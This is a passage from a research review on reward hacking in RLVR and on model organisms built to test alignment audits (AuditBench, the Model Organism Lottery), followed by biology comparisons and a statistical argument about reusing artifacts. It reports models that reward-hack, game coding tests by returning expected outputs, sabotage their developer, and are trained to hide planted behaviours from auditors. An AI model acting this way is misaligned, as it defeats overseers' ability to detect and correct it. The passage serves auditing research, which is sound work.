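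The choice of model can also make a danger look more common than it is. Gupta and Joshi report that Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Two models, both from the Qwen family, soon began hacking and lost their real ability at the task. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all. On this evidence, a researcher who used only Qwen could underestimate the harm from random errors and overestimate how readily models learn to cheat.

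A model's habits matter because it can exploit a grading error only if it sometimes produces what the error rewards. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the survey, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model that already writes Python in most of its answers would probably start exploiting such an error very quickly.

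### Have researchers changed their models?

Some researchers now test several families. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on majority-vote rewards and found that the Llama base model collapsed by step 40, while the Qwen one lasted until about step 200. The models also differed in size, with 8 billion parameters for Llama and 1.5 billion for Qwen. To address the contamination problem, AI2 released an open setup for reinforcement learning from a base model with *Olmo 3* (2025), and removed test problems from the data.

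Qwen nevertheless remains the usual choice. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, although some also use other models. As late as November 2026, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the MATH training problems.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, found that the share of papers using a single model family fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in the first half of 2026. The figures cover every field that uses language models, so they don't show that the spurious-reward experiments caused the change. Qwen appeared in 62.1% of the 2026 papers that used several families. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), 69% of new derivative models (modified versions of existing models) were based on Qwen by February 2026.

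Moving to a newer Qwen model does not necessarily avoid contamination. When Yan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B partial test problems, it showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

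## Released models with planted misbehaviour

Outside researchers had to work out what Qwen2.5 had already learned before they could explain its results. The developers of a model organism, by contrast, know what they planted, so they can use the model to test audits, in which investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. Several suites of model organisms are now public, and research on them suggests that an audit's success depends heavily on how the developers planted the behaviour.

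### What the organisms are for

The 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* ranks demonstrations of misalignment by how realistic they are. In the least realistic, researchers explicitly train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that it can. Misbehaviour that appears even though developers designed the training to prevent it is the most realistic, and gives evidence about how likely the failure is in practice. The post recommends starting with the least realistic demonstrations and gradually doing less to make the model misbehave.

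In *Three types of model organism*, a 2026 post, Francis Rhys Ward sorts organisms by purpose instead:

- Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible in order to test a safeguard. Sleeper agents, which misbehave only when a trigger appears, test whether safety training can remove bad behaviour.
- Natural organisms show how a failure could arise from realistic training. Ward's example is emergent misalignment.
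- Constructed organisms have the feared property because researchers trained it in by whatever method worked. An example is a model trained to scheme, so that researchers can study how a scheming model behaves.

Some readers could not see the difference between worst-case and constructed organisms. Ward answered that a worst-case organism has to be difficult but need not be realistic, while a constructed one only has to resemble the real case.

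Ward classes AuditBench, a suite of models with hidden behaviours, as worst-case model organisms. The idea is that a safeguard that works on a harder problem than the real one should also work on the real one. One commenter thought this was unsafe to rely on, because researchers can use an organism to show that a failure exists, but never to rule failures out. Ward agreed that researchers need good reason to believe their organism is harder than the real case, but that belief is now in doubt for released organisms.

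### Two recipes

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 model organisms in February 2026, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two methods of planting it with two methods of discouraging the model from admitting to it.

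One way to plant a behaviour is to train the organism on demonstrations of it. Researchers prompt a second language model to act out the behaviour in conversations, then train the organism to produce the same replies. AuditBench uses 3,000 such conversations for each behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary ones so that the organism still behaves normally most of the time.

The other recipe trains on synthetic documents that describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of an AI called PRISM-4, in which evaluators observed the behaviour. After this training, the organism behaves as the documents describe when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

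According to the project's announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on demonstrations. They then trained the models further against confessing, using a weaker and a stronger version of the training. Both versions lowered the rates, and the stronger one brought them down to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

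### An agent with interchangeable tools

To compare auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues built an investigator agent, a language model that questions an organism over many turns. The agent can always chat with the organism, and the researchers give it one additional tool at a time. It then makes ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of organism and tool.

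Some of the tools work only with text. Prefilling lets the agent write the beginning of the organism's reply, user sampling has the organism write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a passage outside the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, another model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the tool returns all the results together. White-box tools read or alter the organism's internal activity.

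| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the organism's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The training recipe affected success about as much as the tool did. Average success across tools was 51.3% for organisms trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for organisms trained on demonstrations with the stronger version. In the second group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone, and the best tool raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

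White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of organisms, but lowered it by between three and four points on those with the stronger training against confessing. Someone who tested the tools only on the easiest group would have concluded that they help.

### Good evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

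One reason was that the agent underused its tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Another was that organisms steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating it.

The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming in the organism's internal activity, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

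Tools did sometimes help considerably. With chat alone, the agent identified one organism's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, raised it to 14.

The gap is partly due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Until then, a tool's good performance in isolation is weak evidence that it would improve an audit.

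### Traces left by narrow training

Both recipes are forms of narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model on data focused on one subject. Cloud and Slocum (2025) warned in *Narrow finetuning is different* that this can make the subject unnaturally prominent in the model. Slocum had planted false facts in models to create test cases for audits, but the cases were too easy because colleagues could find signs of the false facts in the models' internal activity even before anyone had asked a relevant question.

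Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured the effect. They ran each organism and the model it came from on the same 10,000 passages of web text, which had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated:

δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before fine-tuning)

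Here h_j is the model's internal activity at position j in its middle layer, expressed as a list of numbers. When the researchers translated the difference δ_j into words, 20% to 80% of the words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the type of organism and the model. If fine-tuning had affected only the planted subject, δ_j should have revealed little about it. The researchers also added the difference to the organism's internal activity as it wrote. When they did this to an organism trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it gave a method for baking cakes.

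The study covered 33 model organisms made from seven models. An agent that received this information and could ask five questions identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. For more detailed descriptions, the rates were 30% and 1%, respectively.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Because every training example concerns the same subject, a model can make better predictions by favouring that subject in every context. To test this, they removed the trace from three models. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

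Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces. Even one unrelated passage for every ten documents made a clear difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify more than the general subject. But in one Llama model, the planted false beliefs also became weaker, so some of the apparent improvement in realism may have come from planting the behaviour less successfully.

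### The Model Organism Lottery

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two effects by planting the same behaviour in several ways, adjusting the training until each model showed it about equally often, and then comparing how easily interpretability methods could find it. The paper's first version, from July 2026, has 54 model organisms, and a later one has 61.

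The three behaviours are harmless. One organism believes eight false facts about baking cakes, another prefers Italian food, and the third brings up submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. For each behaviour, the researchers used seven training methods:

- demonstrations, with and without unrelated data
- synthetic documents, with and without unrelated data
- preference pairs and DPO, with and without unrelated data
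- integrated training, which adds the planted preference pairs to the model's original DPO stage

Applying all seven to OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B gives 42 organisms. The other 19 repeat some of the OLMo organisms with the training data in a different order or from a different source. The integrated version was possible with OLMo because its original training data are public. The planted examples made up less than 2.5% of that stage, according to the researchers' summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*.

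To match the organisms, Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each one showed its behaviour on prompts that should trigger it. Almost all versions had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version of the same behaviour. On unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. They also tested whether a language model could guess the behaviour from ordinary answers. It did moderately well on the OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents, so the researchers left this pair and its Gemma counterparts out of the main results.

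They then applied four interpretability methods: activation oracles, steering with the kind of difference that Minder and colleagues had used, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences in how a model's layers represent information. In the main tests, all four methods could compare the organism with a model that lacked the planted behaviour.

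The success of interpretability methods varied widely among model organisms that behaved almost alike. No ranking of the training methods held across all behaviours, models and interpretability methods. Changing the source of the training data also changed the results for the submarine organisms. Changing the order of the data made little difference for the baking organisms, the only ones tested this way.

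Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find either. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and about the same in four. This conflicts with the result from Minder and colleagues. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally strong, which may explain some of the conflict, but the two studies also used different models and methods.

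### Why some organisms were harder to read

The integrated organisms were among the hardest to interpret. They had the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in nearly every comparison, though the logit lens did well on the integrated Italian-food organism. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 10.8% of attempts on integrated organisms, compared with 41.1% across all the trained organisms. DPO may explain part of this gap, since the integrated organisms were trained with it and most of the others were not.

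The overfitting explanation would predict this result. Integrated training scatters the planted examples among many others, so the model gains little from always being ready for submarines. The change is also harder to pick out from everything else the model learned in the same broad training stage.

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 distilled variants, or students, by training clean models on answers from an existing organism or from a model prompted to show the behaviour. They excluded one student because its answers were incoherent. Activation oracles were right 16.3% of the time for students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% for trained organisms. The average for these students ranged from 5.6% to 28.9%, depending on how the researchers had trained the teacher.

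One possible explanation is that the original training data have an unnatural style. Training on synthetic documents and specially written conversations may change a model in ways that have little to do with the planted behaviour. A student model is trained only on its teacher's answers, in which the behaviour appears within otherwise ordinary text. The researchers propose this hypothesis but did not test it.

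### What earlier success rates measured

These results make it hard to interpret a success rate from one recipe. In Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a single model trained with a hidden objective, and three found it. This shows that skilled people can find such an objective in at least one model, but it doesn't give a success rate for other models.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding conversations. The white-box results in the Lottery study therefore don't directly affect this finding, but the AuditBench results do, because success with conversational tools also varied with the training recipe.

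Many of the best white-box results also depend on comparing the model with a clean version. Szablewski and colleagues generally got weaker results without one. An investigator auditing a developer's new model may not have a version known to be free of the problem.

The Lottery study also does not show how hard it would be to find misbehaviour that nobody planted. Its models have only about a billion parameters, and the planted behaviours are trivial. Integrated training changes only one stage of a long process, and the study had no naturally misaligned model for comparison. Matching model organisms on how often they show a behaviour may also miss differences in how they show it.

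Poor construction can also make an organism harder to interpret, as well as easier. Wang and colleagues reran two of the interpretability methods on 19 organisms from the Lottery suite. The logit lens worked better on organisms that had kept more of the original model's abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 for general knowledge and 0.61 for conversation. Two baking organisms each showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and the logit lens found fewer relevant words in it. Traces of narrow training can raise a method's success rate and damage to the model can lower it, so an investigator who sees only the final rate cannot separate the two effects.

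### Are the organisms "fried"?

In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argued that many released organisms were too damaged to represent realistic models. The research group tested AuditBench organisms, models with emergent misalignment, and models trained to have personalities, such as poetic or loving ones.

Most organisms kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but became worse at following instructions and predicting web text. Almost all also scored lower on preference coherence, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistent a model's preferences are. More capable models tend to score higher on it. One AuditBench organism made from Qwen3 14B used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model.

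Some organisms also produced text from their training documents without being asked. The group collected 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen organisms without telling them they were PRISM-4. The organisms mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of the completions. In a judged sample of 300 such mentions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. If the sample is representative, roughly 3% of all completions revealed the hidden behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt.

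One of AuditBench's creators replied that they had deliberately trained the organisms without reasoning and with a new chat format for Qwen, which probably explained the broken reasoning sections. They had hardly used the Qwen organisms themselves, and their main results came from Llama. Another commenter had also seen this kind of training badly damage reasoning models, which supports the explanation and confirms that the damage can be real.

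In another reply, a commenter questioned the metrics, arguing that predicting web text is a poor test of a model trained to hold conversations. The commenter added that the losses on MMLU were small, and that nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions as well as before. The commenter thought the preference score might reflect something real, but that the organisms were mostly worse assistants whose planted traits were too prominent. That would matter for testing audits, but much less for studying emergent misalignment.

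The replies weaken the general claim of damage more than they weaken the finding about leaked text. Training without reasoning does not explain why a model would mention PRISM-4 when asked to "imagine a world". Independent researchers commenting on the post had found similar leaks in many other public model organisms. They reported that an auditor using a tool designed to surface such text found the planted behaviour in 73% of AuditBench cases, and in nearly all of those trained on documents. Leakage may also explain some of AuditBench's own results, since scaffolded text completion succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs on organisms trained on documents.

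Although the Qwen organisms were marginal to AuditBench, they matter to later research. A 14B model takes much less compute to run than a 70B one, and other groups have used them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them before use. To pass, an organism had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. An auditing tool that failed on one of the other six might have failed because there was little behaviour to find.

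AuditBench also reports a flaw in its own training data. In the data for the stronger training against confessing, an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. As a result, some organisms finished their replies and then invented the user's next message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. Three of the corrected organisms kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests, though they sometimes invented facts or went off topic. This suggests that severe damage is avoidable, but three organisms are a small sample.

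Developers had rarely looked for such damage. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all of them had measured the planted behaviour, while only four had even partly measured general conversation. They recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, and then averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_organism

At q = 1 this is the organism as trained, and at q = 0 it is the original model. A value in between can restore some of the lost abilities while keeping most of the planted behaviour.

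### Uses that survive the criticism

A model organism that is unrealistic in some ways can still show that a failure is possible. If it keeps a planted behaviour after safety training, that training does not always work. If a tool misses an obvious planted behaviour in an otherwise normal model, that is good evidence against the tool. Finding the behaviour is weaker evidence that the tool works, because leaked text or traces of narrow training may have made the task easy.

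Natural organisms avoid part of the problem because researchers want to study the training itself. Cloud and Slocum point out that some AI companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so experiments on emergent misalignment apply directly to those products. They also suggest that a scheming model's goals might be prominent even when it is not scheming, which would make some of the apparent flaws in today's organisms realistic.

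Organisms also remain useful for comparing auditing tools if the comparison covers several recipes. Szablewski and colleagues recommend reporting how often each organism shows its behaviour and giving little weight to results from any single organism. Ward similarly argues that a finding is more convincing when it appears in organisms built in independent ways. Shared releases make this independence harder to achieve. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, used four of AuditBench's document collections and copied its two-stage training procedure, so its organisms probably share some of AuditBench's peculiarities.

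The most direct use of these models is to test whether a particular audit catches a particular threat. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and they limited their conclusion to overt sabotage.

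## How shared materials have steered machine learning and biology

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where large research communities work on a few species such as the mouse and the fruit fly. Machine learning researchers similarly rely on a few popular datasets, and several studies have measured how heavily they do. Philosophers of biology have examined when a result from one species is good evidence about another. Alignment researchers face the same question when they study one model to learn about others.

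### How much machine learning relies on a few datasets

In *DataFinder*, Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023) identified the public datasets used in 17,495 AI papers. Their program counted a dataset as used if the paper cited the work that introduced it and named it twice in sections such as "experiments" or "results". They checked 200 of these matches by hand and judged 185 correct.

One study looked at natural language processing, computer vision, robotics and general machine learning. In every field, over half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a moving car.

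These papers may also have used less popular datasets. In a smaller, hand-labelled sample, the median paper used three datasets, and the program tended to find fewer. Viswanathan and colleagues also took their list of datasets from Papers With Code, a public index that mostly left out datasets few people use. The true concentration was therefore probably somewhat lower.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared datasets whose first recorded results date from 2018, so that older datasets had no extra time to accumulate papers. In this group, the most popular 22% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 78%. Among language datasets of all ages, the top 10% appeared in as many papers as the rest. For computer vision, the equivalent shares were 21% in the 2018 group and 5% across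 all ages.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked for concentration among people working on the same task, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition. They measured it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With their correction for small samples, it is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets in use for a task, xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses. G is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If a task has five datasets, one used 17 times and the others twice each, G is 0.6, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for task size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that G had risen by 0.11 since 2015. The rise was smaller in natural language processing, where the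 size and even the direction of the change depended on the statistical model.

Researchers also relied heavily on datasets borrowed from other tasks. In half of the 133 tasks, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 57.8% of dataset use. Researchers kept creating datasets for their own tasks but used them less than the borrowed ones. In the median task, 62.5% of the different datasets in use had been made for that task, so a shortage of new datasets does not explain the borrowing. Language researchers were again an exception and borrowed less, with a median rate of 27.4%.

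Over half of all dataset use involved datasets from just twelve institutions. Koch and colleagues suggest that this lets a few companies, governments and universities shape research agendas, but say that testing this was beyond the scope of their study. They also give two harmless reasons for the concentration. Researchers have to work on a benchmark together for a while to find out whether it is any good, and only a few institutions have access to some kinds of data, such as medical records.

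The three studies are not fully independent, because they all used Papers With Code, an index compiled by volunteers and automated searches. Gaps in the index therefore affect all three sets of results. Koch and colleagues found that it over-represented recent papers, but that the papers it missed tended to have little influence.

### Counting reuse in alignment research

None of these studies reports a separate figure for alignment. Koch and colleagues' data end in June 2021, before Anthropic released HH-RLHF. Natural language processing is the closest field they covered, and they suggest that its researchers may borrow less because text datasets are easier to make. That reason would not apply to human preference data, which are expensive. Gupta and Joshi's count of studies that use Qwen models is closer to a figure for alignment, but it covers only one kind of artifact and one topic.

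A fuller count would be feasible. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) traced 172 open datasets through 204 papers in a small field that studies data about learning, and found that 116 of them had already appeared elsewhere. Winning a prize in the field did not guarantee reuse, since two winning datasets were used six times each but another was used only once. A similar study of alignment would also have to count models, because research on overoptimization has shared a gold model as well as a dataset.

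### What makes a species a model organism

Biologists choose some animals because they suit a single research question. Scott Gilbert, for example, studies terrapins because they turn soft tissue into bone, although they are hard to obtain and keep. In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) call such animals "experimental organisms" and reserve "model organism" for species that also have standard strains, shared infrastructure, a committed community and a claim to represent many other species.

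A standard strain is a laboratory population that varies as little as possible from one generation to the next. Biologists often call it the "wild type", although they produced it by breeding or genetic manipulation. Pythia's saved weights are even more uniform, since every copy of a file is identical. But the weights behind a name can still change, as reportedly happened with two of the smallest Pythia models.

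Fruit fly researchers share stock centres, which distribute strains, and databases such as FlyBase, which pool findings about the species. Hugging Face distributes models in a similar way, but its records are less detailed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models there and found a model card for 67% of them. The median card had about 238 words, and cards tended to get shorter as developers built new models from old ones.

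Members of model organism communities are also expected to contribute strains and data, and sometimes to help maintain the databases. In alignment research, corrections to a shared artifact can remain separate from the original. Liu and colleagues, for instance, put their corrected HH-RLHF labels in a new dataset, so anyone who downloads the original still gets the old labels.

Ankeny and Leonelli describe what an organism represents by its target, the phenomenon under study, and its scope, the range of species to which the results should apply. When physiologists studied breathing in frogs, the target was respiration and the scope was mammals. Model organisms have a broad scope, and their target is the whole living organism.

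Pythia is closer to a biologist's model organism than AuditBench is, because researchers usually study it in the hope of learning about language models in general. They have used it to study memorization, bias, circuits and overoptimization. AuditBench's models have the narrower purpose of testing how well an audit finds hidden behaviour. They resemble what biologists call surrogates, which stand in for something specific, such as a human disease.

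According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), a surrogate has to match its target only in the processes relevant to the study, but it must respond to interventions as the target does. Medical researchers often choose animals that show the right symptoms, even if the underlying cause differs. Developers of AI model organisms do something similar when they match models by rate of misbehavior. The Lottery study found that models matched this way can still respond very differently to interpretability tools, so matching symptoms is not enough for testing those tools.

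### Official recognition and convenience

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of biology, gave eight species official status as model organisms in 2000, including the mouse, rat, fruit fly and zebrafish, and had expanded the list to 13 by 2007. In 2016 an NIH official reported that projects using model organisms won grants at a higher rate than applications overall. Ankeny and Leonelli describe researchers who felt pressure to work on these species or to argue that their own species was a model organism too.

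The higher success rate doesn't prove that the label attracted the funding, because most of the listed species already had a long record of productive research. The evidence that these species crowded out others is also mixed. In the journal *Genetics*, the share of articles on other species fell sharply after 1960, to 25% in 2010, according to a study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a study of 817,239 publications found that model organisms' share of biological research fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. One specialty can concentrate on a few species while biology as a whole does not, so a single figure for all of alignment research could be misleading.

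Alignment researchers have mostly attributed their choices to precedent, not a funder's preference. Those who used AlpacaFarm or Qwen2.5 cited earlier studies. Kaplan (2025) raises a similar concern about convention in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, arguing that neuroscientists rarely choose the most representative species. They mainly follow cost, convenience and custom, especially when they take an organism from another field for its good track record and existing methods. Kaplan concludes that many neuroscience studies are a weak basis for claims about other species.

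Coste and colleagues repurposed Pythia to study reward models. It was a reasonable choice for testing whether overoptimization occurs outside OpenAI, but it gave them less reason to think that their remedy would work equally well elsewhere.

An organism chosen for convenience can also turn out to be a good one to study. Fruit flies breed quickly in small spaces, and their seasonal life cycle happened to fit the academic calendar. Researchers discovered some of the flies' most useful features, such as the giant chromosomes in their salivary glands, only later. But the convenience of fruit flies is no reason to expect findings about them to apply to people.

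### Why results can transfer between species

Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, say that the reason for generalizing from one species to another often comes from common descent. If several related species share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and other descendants probably kept it. For example, biologists had no live colossal squid to study, so they estimated its metabolic rate from smaller squid in the same family. The argument is strongest for basic mechanisms, which evolution is less likely to change. It is weaker when biologists are unsure how closely two species are related or whether a trait has lasted.

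A species can be unrepresentative of others even if they share a common ancestor. Ankeny and Leonelli note that the fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans* are both highly specialized, and that their genes often differ greatly from the corresponding genes in mammals. Levy and Currie add that choosing species because they are easy to experiment on biases the sample. Critics argue that popular laboratory species tend to lack complex life cycles, for example, so studying more of these species would not correct the bias.

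Biologists can also use a broad similarity as evidence for a detailed one. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a squid's unusually large nerve fibre to work out how nerve impulses travel. Other researchers had found that sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and even algae. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore suggested that the detailed mechanism might be the same in many organisms. This argument does not require common descent, so it is easier to apply to language models.

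### What language models have in common

Some language models have a common ancestor because developers often train a new model from an existing one's weights. Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family had more similar descriptions than models chosen at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. They attribute this to models changing quickly and in consistent directions, such as from multilingual to English-only. They compared written descriptions and labels, not behaviour, so the study doesn't show which abilities or faults a new model inherits.

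Models from different developers usually have no common ancestor of this kind, but they may still resemble each other because they have similar architectures, learn from overlapping text and are all trained to predict the next token. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers have no clear principles for deciding when such similarities are enough to generalize a finding from one model to another. Trott suggests asking separately whether two models have components that do the same job, develop at the same time, sit in similar positions, connect to other components in the same way, or have similar weights.

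To test two of these, Trott studied a simple kind of attention head in nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads direct attention from each token to the one before it. The score for head h on a sentence of n tokens is:

R_h = [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

The sum runs from the second token to the last, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to the previous token. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1. At all four sizes, strong heads of this kind appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest scores. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes.

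This is good evidence that models with the same design and data develop one basic mechanism at about the same time. It is an easy case, though, because attending to the previous token helps almost any language model. Trott measured where the heads directed attention, which does not fully establish what they do. Larger models developed the heads earlier and more strongly, so even this result does not transfer exactly between sizes.

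### Where the comparison breaks down

Models with similar architecture, data and training can still behave differently. Pythia models trained with different random seeds often gave different answers to the same question. Attention heads that suppress repeated names help Pythia but hinder GPT-2, and training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5 far more than Llama or OLMo 2.

Models that look broadly similar can also differ in detail. Pythia and OLMo-1B both go through the early dip in accuracy that Dahiya and Blondin studied, but the intervention that helped Pythia during the dip did far less for OLMo-1B. The dip may therefore have different mechanisms in the two models, although the argument that Hodgkin and Huxley used might lead one to expect the same mechanism in both.

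Models can also acquire traits from outside their own family. Levy and Currie discuss a similar problem in bacteria, which can pass genes directly to unrelated bacteria, making their ancestry harder to trace. A developer can train a Llama model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, or merge the weights of two models. Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their analysis of family resemblance because these models have more than one parent. If a result holds in both Llama and DeepSeek models, researchers need to check whether one was trained on the other's outputs before treating the two as separate evidence.

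Biologists originally collected fruit flies from the wild and could compare laboratory strains with wild ones, but researchers who plant a hidden goal in a model generally have no naturally misaligned models to compare it with. Even if the model shares its ancestry with an ordinary assistant, the planted trait does not come from that ancestry, so shared ancestry gives no reason to think a natural version of the trait would work the same way.

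Models trained to misbehave can still be useful in the way that flour beetles were to the biologist Michael Wade, who used them to learn how selection acts on groups and individuals rather than to learn about beetles. Levy and Currie treat Wade's work as theoretical modelling, which depends on showing that the experiment and its target share the features that matter. For a model trained to misbehave, those features include the training process as well as the behaviour.

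Language model researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can repeat a model's development, changing only the data, the starting weights or the training method, and see whether a result still holds. They can also test another available model directly instead of inferring what it would do. But much alignment research is meant to apply to future models whose training nobody has designed yet, and researchers can't do either with those models.

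## What reproducibility gains and what convergence costs

Researchers who cannot test future models have to generalize from the artifacts they have. How safely they can do this depends on the number of different artifacts as well as the number of studies. A simple statistical model separates the effects of the two numbers and shows what researchers gain by using the same artifact.

### Twenty studies on one artifact

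Suppose N studies compare methods A and B, spread evenly over k artifacts. Each study measures the true difference between the methods plus two errors. One error arises because the artifact happens to favour one of the methods. It is the same for every study on that artifact, and it varies between artifacts with variance t². The other error is independent noise, for example from random seeds, with variance s². The average of all N studies then has this variance:

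t²/k + s²/N

The table gives the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, when t and s are both 1.

| Studies (N) | Artifacts (k) | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.32 |

No number of further studies on one artifact brings the figure below 1, which two studies on two artifacts already reach.

Studies on one artifact also tend to agree with each other, which makes the error hard to notice. A reader who estimated uncertainty from how much the 20 studies differ would put the standard deviation of their average at 0.22 instead of 1.02. If the two methods were equally good, the usual 95% confidence interval would then wrongly show a difference about two thirds of the time, instead of 5% of the time.

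The harm from convergence depends on t. If t is 0.2 instead of 1, the standard deviation is 0.30 with one artifact and 0.24 with five, so spreading the studies across artifacts helps little. In alignment research, t is probably not always that small. For example, uncertainty-weighted ensembles beat ordinary reinforcement learning on AlpacaFarm but lost to it on Reddit summaries, although the AlpacaFarm results came from single runs.

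The formula also assumes that the artifacts are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation of r, the variance becomes:

t²[r + (1 − r)/k] + s²/N

If the errors from five artifacts are correlated at r = 0.5, the average of 20 studies on them has a standard deviation of 0.81, compared with 0.50 if the errors are independent. Five preference datasets that all contain GPT-4's judgments may be closer to the correlated case than to the independent one.

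### What sharing cancels out

Many properties of an artifact affect both methods equally, as when hard questions lower both methods' scores. Suppose the difficulty of artifacts has a standard deviation of 3, with t and s still at 1. If a study tests both methods on the same artifact, the difficulty cancels out and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 1.4. If one group tests method A on its own artifact and another group tests method B on a different one, the standard deviation is 4.5. Separate artifacts are useful only if researchers test both methods on each.

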